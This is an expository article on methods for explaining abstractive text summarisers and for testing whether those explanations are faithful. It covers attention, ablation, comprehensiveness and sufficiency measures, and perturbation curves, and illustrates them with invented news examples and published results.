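# Explaining abstractive summarisation models and measuring whether the explanations are faithful

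## What there is to explain in a generated summary

An automatic text summariser is a computer program that produces a short version of a longer text. *Explainability Meets Text Summarization* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes between extractive summarisers, which copy parts of the document, and abstractive summarisers, which write new sentences. Large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text generators behind current chatbots, can do either. *A Comprehensive Survey on Automatic Text Summarization with Exploration of LLM-Based Methods* (2024) counts this flexibility among their main differences from earlier systems.

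Unlike a copied sentence, which can be traced to its source, a sentence that a model has reworded does not show which passages the model used, what it supplied from its training, or how it combined the two. Methods for explaining abstractive summaries try to recover that information. Judging whether their explanations are faithful is harder, because a convincing account of a sentence's origin is easy to produce and may have nothing to do with what the model did.

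### One document summarised twice

Take an invented news item of five sentences:

1. Councillors in Whitby, North Yorkshire, met on Tuesday to discuss the Mill Lane bridge.
2. Engineers reported that floodwater in January had cracked two of its three piers.
3. Repairs will cost £2.4 million and take eight months.
4. The council voted to close the bridge to cars from 1 March, but pedestrians may still use it.
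5. Bus companies warned that the detour will add 20 minutes to some journeys.

An extractive summariser might return sentences 2 and 4 unchanged. A plain text search of the document then finds the source of everything in the summary. The search does not show why the summariser included the cracked piers and not the cost of repairing them, but many extractive systems score every sentence and keep the highest, so the scores are an obvious place to start.

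An abstractive summariser might write: "The North Yorkshire town of Whitby will close a flood-damaged bridge to drivers in March." Searching the document for these words does little to show where the content came from. "Flood-damaged" compresses sentence 2. "Drivers" occurs nowhere in the document and presumably paraphrases "cars". The document never calls Whitby a town. "North Yorkshire" does occur in sentence 1, but a model trained on enough text about England could name Whitby's county without the document. The summary would read the same whether the county came from sentence 1 or from the model's parametric knowledge, which is the knowledge stored in its weights.

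### How a model arrives at the words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If *x* is the document and *y* is a summary made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, the model gives the summary the probability

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Each factor corresponds to one step in generating the summary. The model takes the document and the tokens generated so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "a flood-damaged bridge to", it might give "drivers" 0.5, "cars" 0.3 and "traffic" 0.1. A decoding rule then picks a token, such as the most probable one or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. The model adds this token to the text and repeats the step until it produces a token that marks the end.

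So every word after the first depends on both the document and the summary's earlier words. The "in" before "March" makes a month likely, and the document makes March more likely than May. An explanation of "March" that mentions only sentence 4 leaves out the influence of "in". If the model had opened with "Councillors voted", most of the later probabilities would have been different.

Current summarisers compute these probabilities with a transformer, a neural network whose central operation is attention. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, give the standard formula for self-attention, in which the tokens of one sequence draw information from each other:

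$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right)V$$

The network turns each token into three vectors, a query, a key and a value. These vectors form the rows of the matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, and *d*_q is the length of a query. For each token, the network takes the dot product of its query with every key, and the softmax function converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The token's output is the weighted sum of all the value vectors. A transformer runs many of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel and stacks them in layers.

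Two designs matter for summarisation. The first, used in Meta's BART and Google's PEGASUS, joins an encoder to a decoder. The encoder processes the whole document, in both directions, and produces a vector for each token. The decoder generates the summary, drawing on the document through cross-attention. This uses the formula above, with queries from the summary so far and keys and values from the encoder's vectors. Everything the document contributes passes through cross-attention, so its weights are a natural place to look for an explanation. However, a large weight on the position of "bridge" does not show that the word itself mattered, because the encoder has already mixed information from the surrounding text, possibly including the flood, into that vector.

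The GPT models and most LLMs since have only a decoder. The instruction, the document and the summary so far form one long sequence, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. These models have no separate cross-attention, so the same heads attend to the document, the user's request and the model's earlier output. An investigator can still add up the attention on the document's tokens, but the architecture no longer isolates the document's contribution. Results about cross-attention in BART therefore have no direct counterpart in a current LLM. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2025) traces the field's move from statistical methods to LLMs, and much of the work on explanation was done before that move was complete.

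That older work relies on two news datasets, CNN/Daily Mail, which pairs articles with short summaries, and XSum, which pairs them with very short abstractive ones. The usual score is ROUGE, which counts the word sequences that a generated summary shares with a reference summary. It is a crude measure, because a summary that wrongly says Whitby will "open" the bridge shares all but one of its words with the correct one.

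### What someone may want explained

A person who asks for an explanation of the Whitby summary may want to know why the model chose a single word, such as "drivers" where the document has "cars". They may also want to know which of the document's five sentences shaped the summary as a whole, and how much. The answers can differ, since a sentence may have hardly any effect on the choice of "drivers" and still be the reason the summary is about a bridge.

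Readers may also ask why the summary leaves something out, such as the £2.4 million price. The generation formula has no factor for an omission, because it covers only the tokens that the model wrote. One can compare the probability of the actual summary with that of a summary that includes the price, but someone has to write the alternative first, and its probability depends on the wording.

An engineer might instead want to know which layers and attention heads carried "March" from sentence 4 into the summary. According to Dhaini and colleagues, explanations of the output serve people who read summaries, while explanations of the internal workings serve developers, mostly for debugging. Atakishiyev and colleagues similarly distinguish, for LLMs in general, between explaining particular outputs and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings.

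The literature often draws two further distinctions. The first is between local explanations, which cover one output for one input, such as this summary of this document, and global explanations, which cover the model's overall behaviour, such as a finding that it takes most of its material from the opening sentences of news articles. The second is based on when the explanation is produced. A post-hoc explanation requires extra work after the model has produced its output. A self-explaining model, also called ante-hoc or interpretable by design, produces the explanation as part of producing the output, as a summariser would if it first selected sentences and then wrote from those alone.

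Dhaini and colleagues seem too quick to equate post-hoc methods with methods that work on any model. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, count several gradient-based methods as post-hoc, and computing gradients, the derivatives of the output with respect to the input, requires access to the model's weights. This matters in practice because most of the strongest LLMs are proprietary and, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes, outsiders can reach them only through closed interfaces. Outsiders can do little with these models besides change the input and observe the output.

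A different mistake is to trust a self-explaining model's explanation because the model was designed to provide one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. They give the example of attention weights, which researchers had treated as a built-in explanation before later experiments cast doubt on whether the weights reflect how models reach their outputs.

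### Faithfulness, plausibility and source consistency

Jacovi and Goldberg define the faithfulness of an explanation as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and its plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights never describe what the model did. So neither users' success nor their approval is evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation should play no part in measuring its faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether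 an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation.

Zaman and Belinkov found that the attribution methods that did best on their test of faithfulness were not the ones that agreed best with the words people had highlighted. They compared eight of these methods, which score how much each word influenced the output, on models that classify whether one sentence follows from another. To measure faithfulness, they gave a multilingual model the same sentences in several languages and checked whether each method scored corresponding words alike. The average correlations ranged from almost zero to 0.72. However, a model may really process its weaker languages differently, in which case differing scores would be correct. Because the task was classification and the models were small ones of that period, the study is more useful as evidence that faithfulness and agreement with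 people can differ than as a ranking of methods for explaining summaries.

Source consistency is the property a summary has when the document supports what the summary says. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a simple test, in which a source *P* supports a statement *s* if an ordinary reader would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to *P*, *s*". The reader may make small inferences. For example, if a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, the reader may conclude that, according to the passage, he was 25 when the album was released. The test does not depend on whether *s* is true. If the Whitby item had left out the county, a summary that placed the town in North Yorkshire would be true but would add something the document does not say.

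Much of the summarisation literature also uses "faithfulness" to mean that the source text supports the summary, which causes confusion. Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer use the word this way in *Trust but Verify*, a review of over 40 studies from 2020 to 2025 on evaluating faithfulness in abstractive summarisation. So does a prompt from *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), which instructs an LLM to write a summary, cite up to three supporting sentences for each summary sentence, and explain briefly why each summary sentence matters. Under the heading "Faithfulness", the prompt tells the model not to invent content. A model could follow all these instructions and still give reasons that played no part in how it wrote the summary. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about systems trained on human explanations to generate textual ones. Such training favours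 plausibility and does not guarantee that the explanations are faithful.

Since one property belongs to the summary and the other to the explanation, all four combinations can occur. The third column of the table below is a supposition about what happened inside the model, which nobody can determine from the text in real cases.

| The summary contains | The explanation offered | What the model did | Result |
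|---|---|---|---|
| "close ... to drivers in March" | "March" comes from sentence 4 | Took the month from sentence 4 | Source-consistent summary, faithful explanation |
| "The North Yorkshire town of Whitby" | The county comes from sentence 1 | Supplied the county from its weights | Source-consistent summary, unfaithful explanation |
| "close ... to drivers and pedestrians" | "Pedestrians" comes from sentence 4 | Took the word from sentence 4 and lost the exception | Inconsistent summary, faithful explanation |
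| "close ... to drivers and pedestrians" | Sentence 2 shows that the bridge is unsafe on foot | Took the word from sentence 4 and lost the exception | Inconsistent summary, unfaithful explanation |

The third row would be useful to a developer because the explanation points directly to the clause that the model garbled. The second row can mislead, because anyone who checks the citation finds "North Yorkshire" in sentence 1 and concludes that the model reads its documents carefully. Given a Canadian news item about a bridge in Whitby, Ontario, that leaves out the province, the same model might well put the bridge in England.

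*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes this case for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. If the model recalls an answer from training and then attaches a document that happens to confirm it, the citation is correct but unfaithful. The paper also claims that faithfulness "is not observable from input-output behavior alone", so that one must look inside the model. This is plainly right for a single output but less clear for a series of outputs. If someone deletes the county from sentence 1 and the model still writes "North Yorkshire", that is at least some evidence about where the county came from, obtained without looking inside the model. It is unclear how strong this evidence is, because a model may use the document when it contains the relevant detail and rely on memory only when it doesn't.

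The difficulty begins with the definition, since nobody has a direct view of a model's "true reasoning process". Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests get round this by relying on one of three assumptions:

- **The model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- **The prediction assumption:** a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Zaman and Belinkov built their translation test on this one.
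- **The linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently. Two common measures depend on it: comprehensiveness, how much the output changes when one removes the parts that an explanation names, and sufficiency, how well those parts reproduce the output alone.

None of these assumptions is safe. The Whitby item breaks the third because sentences 1 and 4 both mention a bridge. If either is removed, the model can still learn of the bridge from the other, so a test that removes one sentence at a time could find that neither matters. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the linearity assumption, and they doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful. An explanation simplifies the computation it describes, so some inputs will always expose a mismatch, and researchers who look only for counterexamples will keep finding them. Jacovi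 and Goldberg would rather researchers asked how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

Despite this leniency, they still expect faithfulness to be measured. To show what is at stake, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

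### How far the research had got by 2024

Dhaini and colleagues surveyed the field at that date and classified 19 methods. Of these, 17 give local explanations and two give global ones; ten are self-explaining and nine are post-hoc. The survey covers both extractive and abstractive summarisers. Its database search required the phrase "text summarization" along with a word such as "explainable" or "interpretable", so it will have missed relevant work that uses other terms. It also classifies some methods too generously. For example, it lists a checker by Kryściński and colleagues under surrogate models, which are simpler models that stand in for the one to be explained. The checker measures source consistency, meaning whether the source supports a summary sentence, and does not show how the summariser produced that sentence.

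The figures on evaluation are more worrying than those on methods. Most of the studies evaluated their explanations informally or not at all. Some used ROUGE and other scores to check whether the summaries improved, which measures the quality of the summaries, not of the explanations. Only two of 17 studies had people assess the explanations, with panels of two and three experts. The survey found only one dataset with explanations annotated by people, ExplainMeetSum, which marks the sentences each meeting summary is based on.

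Dhaini and colleagues attribute part of this neglect to the available tools, most of which are designed for computer vision or text classification. The 2026 paper on energy-based surrogates similarly argues that explanation methods that need no access to a model's internals typically assume a well-defined output. A classifier outputs a single label, and changes in that label's probability can be measured, but a summary is a sequence of choices, each dependent on the ones before it.

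No later survey appears to specifically cover explaining summaries. The closest are Lamsiyah and colleagues' review of source consistency, Atakishiyev and colleagues' review of LLM explanations in general, and *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), which covers text that comes with its evidence.

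## Testing an explanation by changing what the model reads

Most tests of faithfulness treat an explanation as a claim about causes. If the model got "March" from sentence 4 of the Whitby item, then deleting or altering sentence 4 should lower the probability of "March" more than doing the same to another sentence would. The comparison is essential because removing any text usually shifts a model's probabilities a little.

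In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use this idea to define faithful citation for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The cited document must be among those the model received, support the statement, and have had a causal effect on it. This definition implies two testable conditions. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write something different or reach the same statement another way, such as from its memory or a second document. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer doesn't change, the citation shouldn't change either.

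Because the first condition includes the words "by another route", it is hard to refute a claim that a citation is faithful. A statement may still appear in the summary after its source is deleted, as Whitby's county might. A large change after a deletion is therefore fairly good evidence that the deleted part influenced the summary (though the gap itself may have disrupted the model), while a small change is much weaker evidence that it had no influence.

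### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for a classifier

Most later work uses two measures from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that classify text. It combines seven datasets for tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. People have marked the passages in each dataset that support the right answer.

Let *m*(*x*)_j be the probability that a classifier *m* gives to class *j*, the class it predicts for the text *x*. Let *r* be the parts of *x* that an explanation names, and *x*∖*r* the text without them. Then

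$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive, and the explanation is the phrase "a delight from start to finish". Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the phrase is removed, so if the probability falls to 0.4, comprehensiveness is 0.5. Sufficiency is the drop when only the phrase is kept, so if the phrase alone gives 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the phrase raises the probability.

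Many methods give every token an attribution score and leave open how many tokens count as the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues first set the number to the average length of the passages people had marked in that dataset. This is cheap, but it ties the result to one cutoff, so they also averaged over five, namely the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\left[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\right]$$

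Here *B* is the set of cutoffs, and *r*_k contains the tokens up to cutoff *k*. Presumably *k* = 0 means that no tokens are removed. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". Sufficiency has an analogous average.

As a baseline, they also ranked the tokens at random ten times and averaged the results. On FEVER, a dataset of claims that source texts support or refute, ranking tokens by attention weight gave a comprehensiveness of 0.037 and a sufficiency of 0.122. Random ranking gave 0.034 and 0.122, so attention weights were barely better than random by this test. LIME, a method that fits a simple surrogate model to the classifier's responses to perturbed inputs, did much better, with 0.212 and 0.014.

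The two measures can also disagree. On e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, removing the words that attention ranked highest weakened the prediction slightly more than removing random words (comprehensiveness of 0.105 against 0.081), but keeping only those words supported the prediction less well than keeping random ones (sufficiency of 0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better).

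The classifiers in these experiments were small by present standards, and most were built on BERT, a 2018 Google language model, so the ranking of methods is of historical interest. The formulas have remained more useful, although DeYoung and colleagues offered them only as a starting point and said that how to measure faithfulness was still an open question.

### What takes the place of the class probability

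A summariser predicts no class, so the formulas need another number in place of *m*(*x*)_j. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use the term scalarizer for a function that supplies one. Their preferred scalarizer, where the model's probabilities are available, is the average log probability of the original summary's tokens. If *y* is the summary that the model wrote from the full document *x*, and *x*′ is a changed version of the document, then

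$$S(x') = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x')$$

The evaluator gives the model the changed document and feeds it the original summary one token at a time, instead of having it generate a new one, and records the probability the model assigns to each next token. With a single output token, the formula reduces to the log probability of a class. Replacing *m* with *S* gives comprehensiveness as *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x*∖*r*) and sufficiency as *S*(*x*) − *S*(*r*).

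*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) applies the same subtraction to the log probability of an answer. Its cutoffs are much smaller than ERASER's. It masks or keeps one to five tokens in short texts, and 1 to 5% of the tokens in long ones.

Some papers, such as *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), add up the log probabilities without dividing by the summary's length, *T*. For a single summary the choice hardly matters, because dividing by *T* shrinks every difference by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking of source sentences. Over a whole dataset, a sum gives more weight to long summaries. But an average can make a large effect on one token look small. If a source sentence determines only one token in a 25-token summary, and removing the sentence lowers that token's log probability by 5, the average falls by just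 0.2.

Computing *S* also requires more access than many commercial models allow. A drastic change to the document may make some of the original tokens very improbable. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that an interface that reports probabilities for only the few most likely tokens may then omit those tokens.

When text is the only available output, the evaluator must have the model summarise the changed document and compare the new summary with the original summary. The evaluator can turn both summaries into vectors that represent their meaning and take the cosine of the angle between them. BERTScore does something similar token by token. A natural language inference model can also be used to estimate whether one summary follows from the other. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* takes a single sentence of the output and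 checks whether the new text as a whole entails it, or else finds the most similar sentence in the new text. Because generation involves chance, it averages the results over three runs.

The choice between log probability and similarity as the score can change which explanation looks more faithful. Suppose that removing the cost of a bridge from the input changes a model's headline from "Council backs £4m bridge" to "Council backs new bridge". The log probability of the original headline falls at the tokens for "£4m", but the similarity score may barely change because the two headlines otherwise agree.

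### A worked example

The example document has four sentences. Sentence A reports that a council has approved a bridge, and B gives the bridge's cost. Sentence C repeats both facts, and D is about the weather. The model summarises the document as "Council backs £4m bridge". All the numbers in the table are invented. The last column converts each average log probability into a geometric mean probability per token.

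| The model reads | Average log probability of the summary | Probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | −0.3 | 0.74 |
| A, C and D | −0.4 | 0.67 |
| A, B and D | −0.4 | 0.67 |
| A and D | −2.1 | 0.12 |
| C alone | −0.5 | 0.61 |

The measures follow by subtraction:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(B) = -0.3 - (-0.4) = 0.1$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(C) = -0.3 - (-0.4) = 0.1$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(B, C) = -0.3 - (-2.1) = 1.8$$

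$$\text{sufficiency}(C) = -0.3 - (-0.5) = 0.2$$

B and C look almost irrelevant when tested one at a time but matter a great deal when tested together, because the model can get the cost from either one if the other is missing. This redundancy breaks the linearity assumption, as the two mentions of a bridge in the Whitby item could have done.

An explanation that names only C scores badly on comprehensiveness, because the model can do without C. It scores well on sufficiency, because C is nearly enough by itself and the summary remains fairly probable with the other three sentences removed. Neither score shows which sentence the model took the cost from when it had the whole document. It could have used B and ignored C, and C would still score 0.2 on sufficiency, because that test leaves the model nothing else to use.

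### Perturbation curves

A perturbation curve extends the removal test from a single set of sentences to a whole ranking. Monteiro Paes and colleagues rank the parts of a document by attribution score divided by length in tokens. They remove the first part, then the first two, and so on until at least half of the tokens have gone, and plot how far the output has changed at each step. Let *q*_k be the share of tokens that the first *k* removals take away, and Δ_k the resulting fall in *S*. With straight lines between the points, the area under the curve is

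$$\text{AUPC} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(q_k - q_{k-1})\,\frac{\Delta_{k-1} + \Delta_k}{2}$$

A good ranking produces a large area because the output changes early. ERASER's area "over" the curve is the same idea, because the drop in output lies above the curve when the output is plotted and below it when the drop itself is plotted.

Suppose an attribution method ranks C first and B second in the bridge document, and all four sentences are equally long. Removing C, a quarter of the document, lowers *S* by 0.1, and removing B as well brings the total fall to 1.8. The area up to that point is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.25. A ranking with C first and the weather sentence second would presumably have a much smaller area, because the cost would still be in B.

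The result depends heavily on where the curve stops. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report areas up to 20% of the tokens, which in the bridge document would end the curve before the second sentence is removed. The area would be 0.008, and the joint effect of B and C would hardly show. In a news article of twenty sentences, the same cutoff covers about four, so the problem is smaller but still present.

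AUPC values also depend on the scalarizer's scale. In the same paper, the best AUPC for the news dataset XSum is 14.7 with DistilBart, a compressed version of BART, and 21.3 with Google's larger Flan-UL2. The first figure uses DistilBart's own log probabilities and the second uses scores from an additional summarisation model, so the difference does not show that Flan-UL2's explanations are better. AUPC is useful for comparing attribution methods when the model, dataset and scalarizer are the same.

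### The same names for different numbers

Papers define "sufficiency" differently, so readers have to check the definition before comparing scores. ERASER reports it as a loss of confidence, and *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, also treats lower values as better. *DePass* (2025), which proposes an attribution method of the same name, reports comprehensiveness as a loss but sufficiency as the confidence that remains, so higher sufficiency is better. The paper on energy-based surrogates reports the remaining confidence for both metrics, so lower comprehensiveness is better. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the prediction changes or stays the same, rather than measuring the size of the change.

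| Source | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | A good explanation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | Probability lost | Probability lost | High, low |
| *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* | Log probability lost | Log probability lost | High, low |
| *DePass* | Confidence lost | Confidence kept | High, high |
| *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* | Score kept | Score kept | Low, high |
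| *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* | How often the prediction changes | How often it stays the same | High, high |

The counting version suits classifiers. It would work poorly for summaries without a rule about which differences matter, because almost any perturbation changes at least one word in the summary.

The energy-based paper also subtracts its comprehensiveness from its sufficiency and calls the difference the faithfulness gap, which should be positive. One of its scorers rescales the log probability so that the full document scores 1 and an empty one 0. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that the bridge summary has an average log probability of −3.3 when the model reads no document. The score is then 0.93 with C alone and 0.97 with everything except C. An explanation that names C has a gap of −0.03, although C contains everything in the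 summary. A single combined score would thus give a reasonable but incomplete explanation a negative value, which in the paper's own experiments is typical of sentences chosen at random.

Some explanations are plain statements without scores, such as a line the model adds saying which sources it relied on. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) compares these lines with the measured influence of each source and distinguishes two errors. An omission leaves out a source that had an influence, and a false attribution names one that had none. The paper sensibly reports both rates, because a model could avoid all omissions by naming every source it received. Most of its experiments supply only one outside source at a time. This avoids the difficulty with B and C, where deleting one source at a time could make an honest "relied on C" count as false.

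### Other families of test

Perturbation is one of six approaches to measuring faithfulness that Wallat and colleagues list, following a survey by Lyu and colleagues. Another is human judgement, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg gave. A third is to check a method against formal axioms, such as those behind Shapley values. These limit how the method distributes its scores, but a method can satisfy them and still give a misleading account of a particular summary. The other three need more discussion.

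White-box tests apply an explanation method to a model whose mechanism is already known. For example, one could build a summariser that passes only the first three sentences of an article to its writing component. If an attribution method then credits the tenth sentence with much of the wording, the method is wrong, and the error can't be blamed on unnatural inputs or the scorer. ERASER includes classifiers of roughly this type, in which one component selects passages and a second makes its prediction from those alone. DeYoung and colleagues regarded these classifiers' explanations as faithful by construction, provided the two components are independent, and did not score them for faithfulness. Even then, the construction shows only what the second component received, not which of those passages affected the prediction or why the first component chose them. The larger limitation of white-box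 tests is that a method that recovers a simple, planted mechanism may still fail on an LLM that nobody designed to work that way.

Stability tests make a change that should not matter and check that the explanation stays much the same. Zaman and Belinkov describe two earlier tests by Ding and Koehn. One compares explanations for slightly altered inputs, and the other compares a model's explanations with those of a smaller model trained to imitate it. Zaman and Belinkov's own test compares attribution scores across translations, with the advantage that both sentences are natural text. When German uses two words for one English word, as in "20 Uhr" for "8pm", they add the two German scores before comparing.

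However, instability may come from the model rather than the explanation method. Zaman and Belinkov found that scores agreed more in languages the model handled more accurately, with a correlation of 0.83. An explanation method can also easily be stable without being accurate. For example, one that always credited the opening sentence of a news article would pass most stability tests, whatever the summariser did. In summarisation, a harmless rewording of the document may also change the summary, leaving two different outputs to explain.

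The third family of tests measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do with new inputs. This comes close to what people want from an explanation, and it can test claims about a model's general behaviour, which deleting sentences from one document cannot. But people who know that news summaries tend to follow the opening paragraph can predict a good deal without an explanation, so the test needs a comparison group that isn't given one.

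*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) applies a related measure, also called sufficiency, to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It gives the reasoning to a second model and measures how uncertain that model remains about the answer. Low uncertainty shows that the reasoning is informative, but the first model might have reached the answer without it. The paper checks several other measures against an outside criterion, whether the reasoning mentions that a planted hint influenced the answer, with four LLMs as judges. One measure, meant to show whether the reasoning was necessary for the answer, was too biased to use by itself.

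Prediction can also expose errors that single deletions miss. An explanation that credits B and C with 0.1 each, and assumes that their effects add up, implies that the bridge summary will have an average log probability of −0.5 when both are removed. The actual value is −2.1. But the tester has to choose which pair to remove, and a document of 30 sentences has 435 pairs.

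## Explaining a single generated word

A single word is easier to explain than a whole summary because it needs no scalarizer. An investigator can change the document and measure how the probability of the chosen token changes. In *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, Xu and Durrett (2021) explained BART's word choices in two stages. They first used ablation to find out whether the model needed the document to choose a word. If it did, they used attribution scores to look for the passages responsible. Ablation needs to come first because an attribution method will rank the source words for any output, even an "of" that the model would have written without the document.

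### Taking the document away

For every token in a generated summary, Xu and Durrett compared three next-token distributions. The first came from the full summariser, a BART model fine-tuned on XSum or CNN/Daily Mail, which was given the whole article. The second came from the same summariser with an empty input, and the third from the original BART language model, which had no training in summarisation and was not given the article either. All three models were also given the earlier words of the summary, as written by the full summariser.

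They measured how far apart two distributions *P* and *Q* were with the L1 distance

$$D(P, Q) = \sum_{w} |P(w) - Q(w)|$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is 0 when the two agree exactly and 2 when they have no token in common. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more popular measure, proved unstable with such a large vocabulary.

The running example is an article about a London mayoral election. In BART's summary, David Cameron urged Londoners to vote Conservative and called Labour's Sadiq Khan "Jeremy Corbyn's man".

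| Next word | Language model, no document | Full summariser | Distance is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| "for" (after "vote") | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| "Khan" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| "mayoral" | 0.01 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| "Cameron" | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.96 |

The last column is simple arithmetic. For "Cameron", the models differ by 0.98 on the word itself, and the probability they leave for all other words (0.99 and 0.01) must differ by at least another 0.98. After "Sadiq", both models continue with "Khan", so the article makes no difference. "Cameron" is improbable after "David" unless the model has the article. "Mayoral" also depends on the article, but BART did not simply copy it from one place.

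Xu and Durrett then plotted every token by the full summariser's distance from the language model and its distance from the no-document summariser. They named four regions of this map.

| Region | Distance from language model | Distance from no-document summariser | Share of XSum tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 69.6% |
| Language-model-like | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 17.6% |
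| Pre-training | Below 0.5 | Above 1.5 | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning | Above 1.5 | Below 0.5 | 2.1% |

The remaining 8% or so lie in the gaps. Xu and Durrett set the boundaries by eye, but they think this does little harm because so many tokens are in the corners or along the edges.

The 17.6% figure does not measure how much of the summaries BART wrote from memory. About half of these tokens are prepositions and determiners. More importantly, the no-document models are still given the summary's earlier words, which the full summariser chose after reading the article. The no-document summariser gives the first token of "Sadiq" a probability of 0.01, against 0.97 for the full one, so the candidate's name does depend on the article. "Khan" only looks independent of the article because the preceding word, "Sadiq", already makes clear who the sentence is about.

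The map can count a word as context-dependent even when the model could supply that word from its weights. The part of the article that Xu and Durrett print mentions "the prime minister" but doesn't name Cameron. When they gave BART only the word "minister" from the article, the probability of "Cameron" rose from 0.01 to 0.90. So BART needed something from the document to write "Cameron", but it could supply the name from its weights. The map would likewise count the county in the Whitby summary as context-dependent even if the document had mentioned only the town.

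Xu and Durrett concede that the method also has the usual weakness of a sufficiency test. BART could take "Khan" from the article every time and still produce the same 0.99.

A more technical doubt about the no-document summariser is that its training never included empty inputs. Xu and Durrett trained another BART to write reference summaries from an empty input, and found that the two models' most probable next tokens agreed 55% of the time. They consider this high, because two models without the article will guess differently wherever the article is needed. This seems a fair defence of the results for the large regions. But the pre-training and fine-tuning regions each hold only about 2% of XSum tokens, and odd predictions from the no-document summariser could easily account for some of those.

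### Memorised articles, stock phrases and fused sentences

Though small, these regions contain the examples most worth investigating. CNN/Daily Mail has more tokens in the pre-training region than XSum does, and some of the language model's predictions there are suspiciously confident. One summary begins "Gail Scott was desperate to emulate Kylie". The language model gives "Jenner" a probability of 0.99 as the next word, while the no-document summariser gives 0.99 to the start of "Minogue", though nothing in the sentence so far justifies such certainty about either name. Xu and Durrett suspected that some of these articles, or their summaries, were in BART's pre-training data.

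Xu and Durrett could not verify what BART's pre-training data contained, so they searched OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, for pages from the two news sites dated March to May 2015. They counted a match when a page shared more than three seven-word sequences with a reference summary. They found matches for 512 of the 11,490 test examples (4.46%) and 442 of the 13,368 validation examples (3.31%), and over 90% of the matches contained large chunks of the summary. The true overlap is probably higher, as the search covered only two sites and three months. The search shows that a model trained on such data could have memorised these articles, but it does not show that BART did. They also mention the possibility that the language model had learned which names tend to occur together and then lost some of this knowledge during fine-tuning.

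The fine-tuning region is easier to explain because it contains phrases that are common in XSum's training summaries, such as "in our series of letters from African journalists", which opens 0.5% of them. The word "from" follows "letters" 49% of the time in XSum and 3% in CNN/Daily Mail. There is no point in searching the article for the source of such a phrase.

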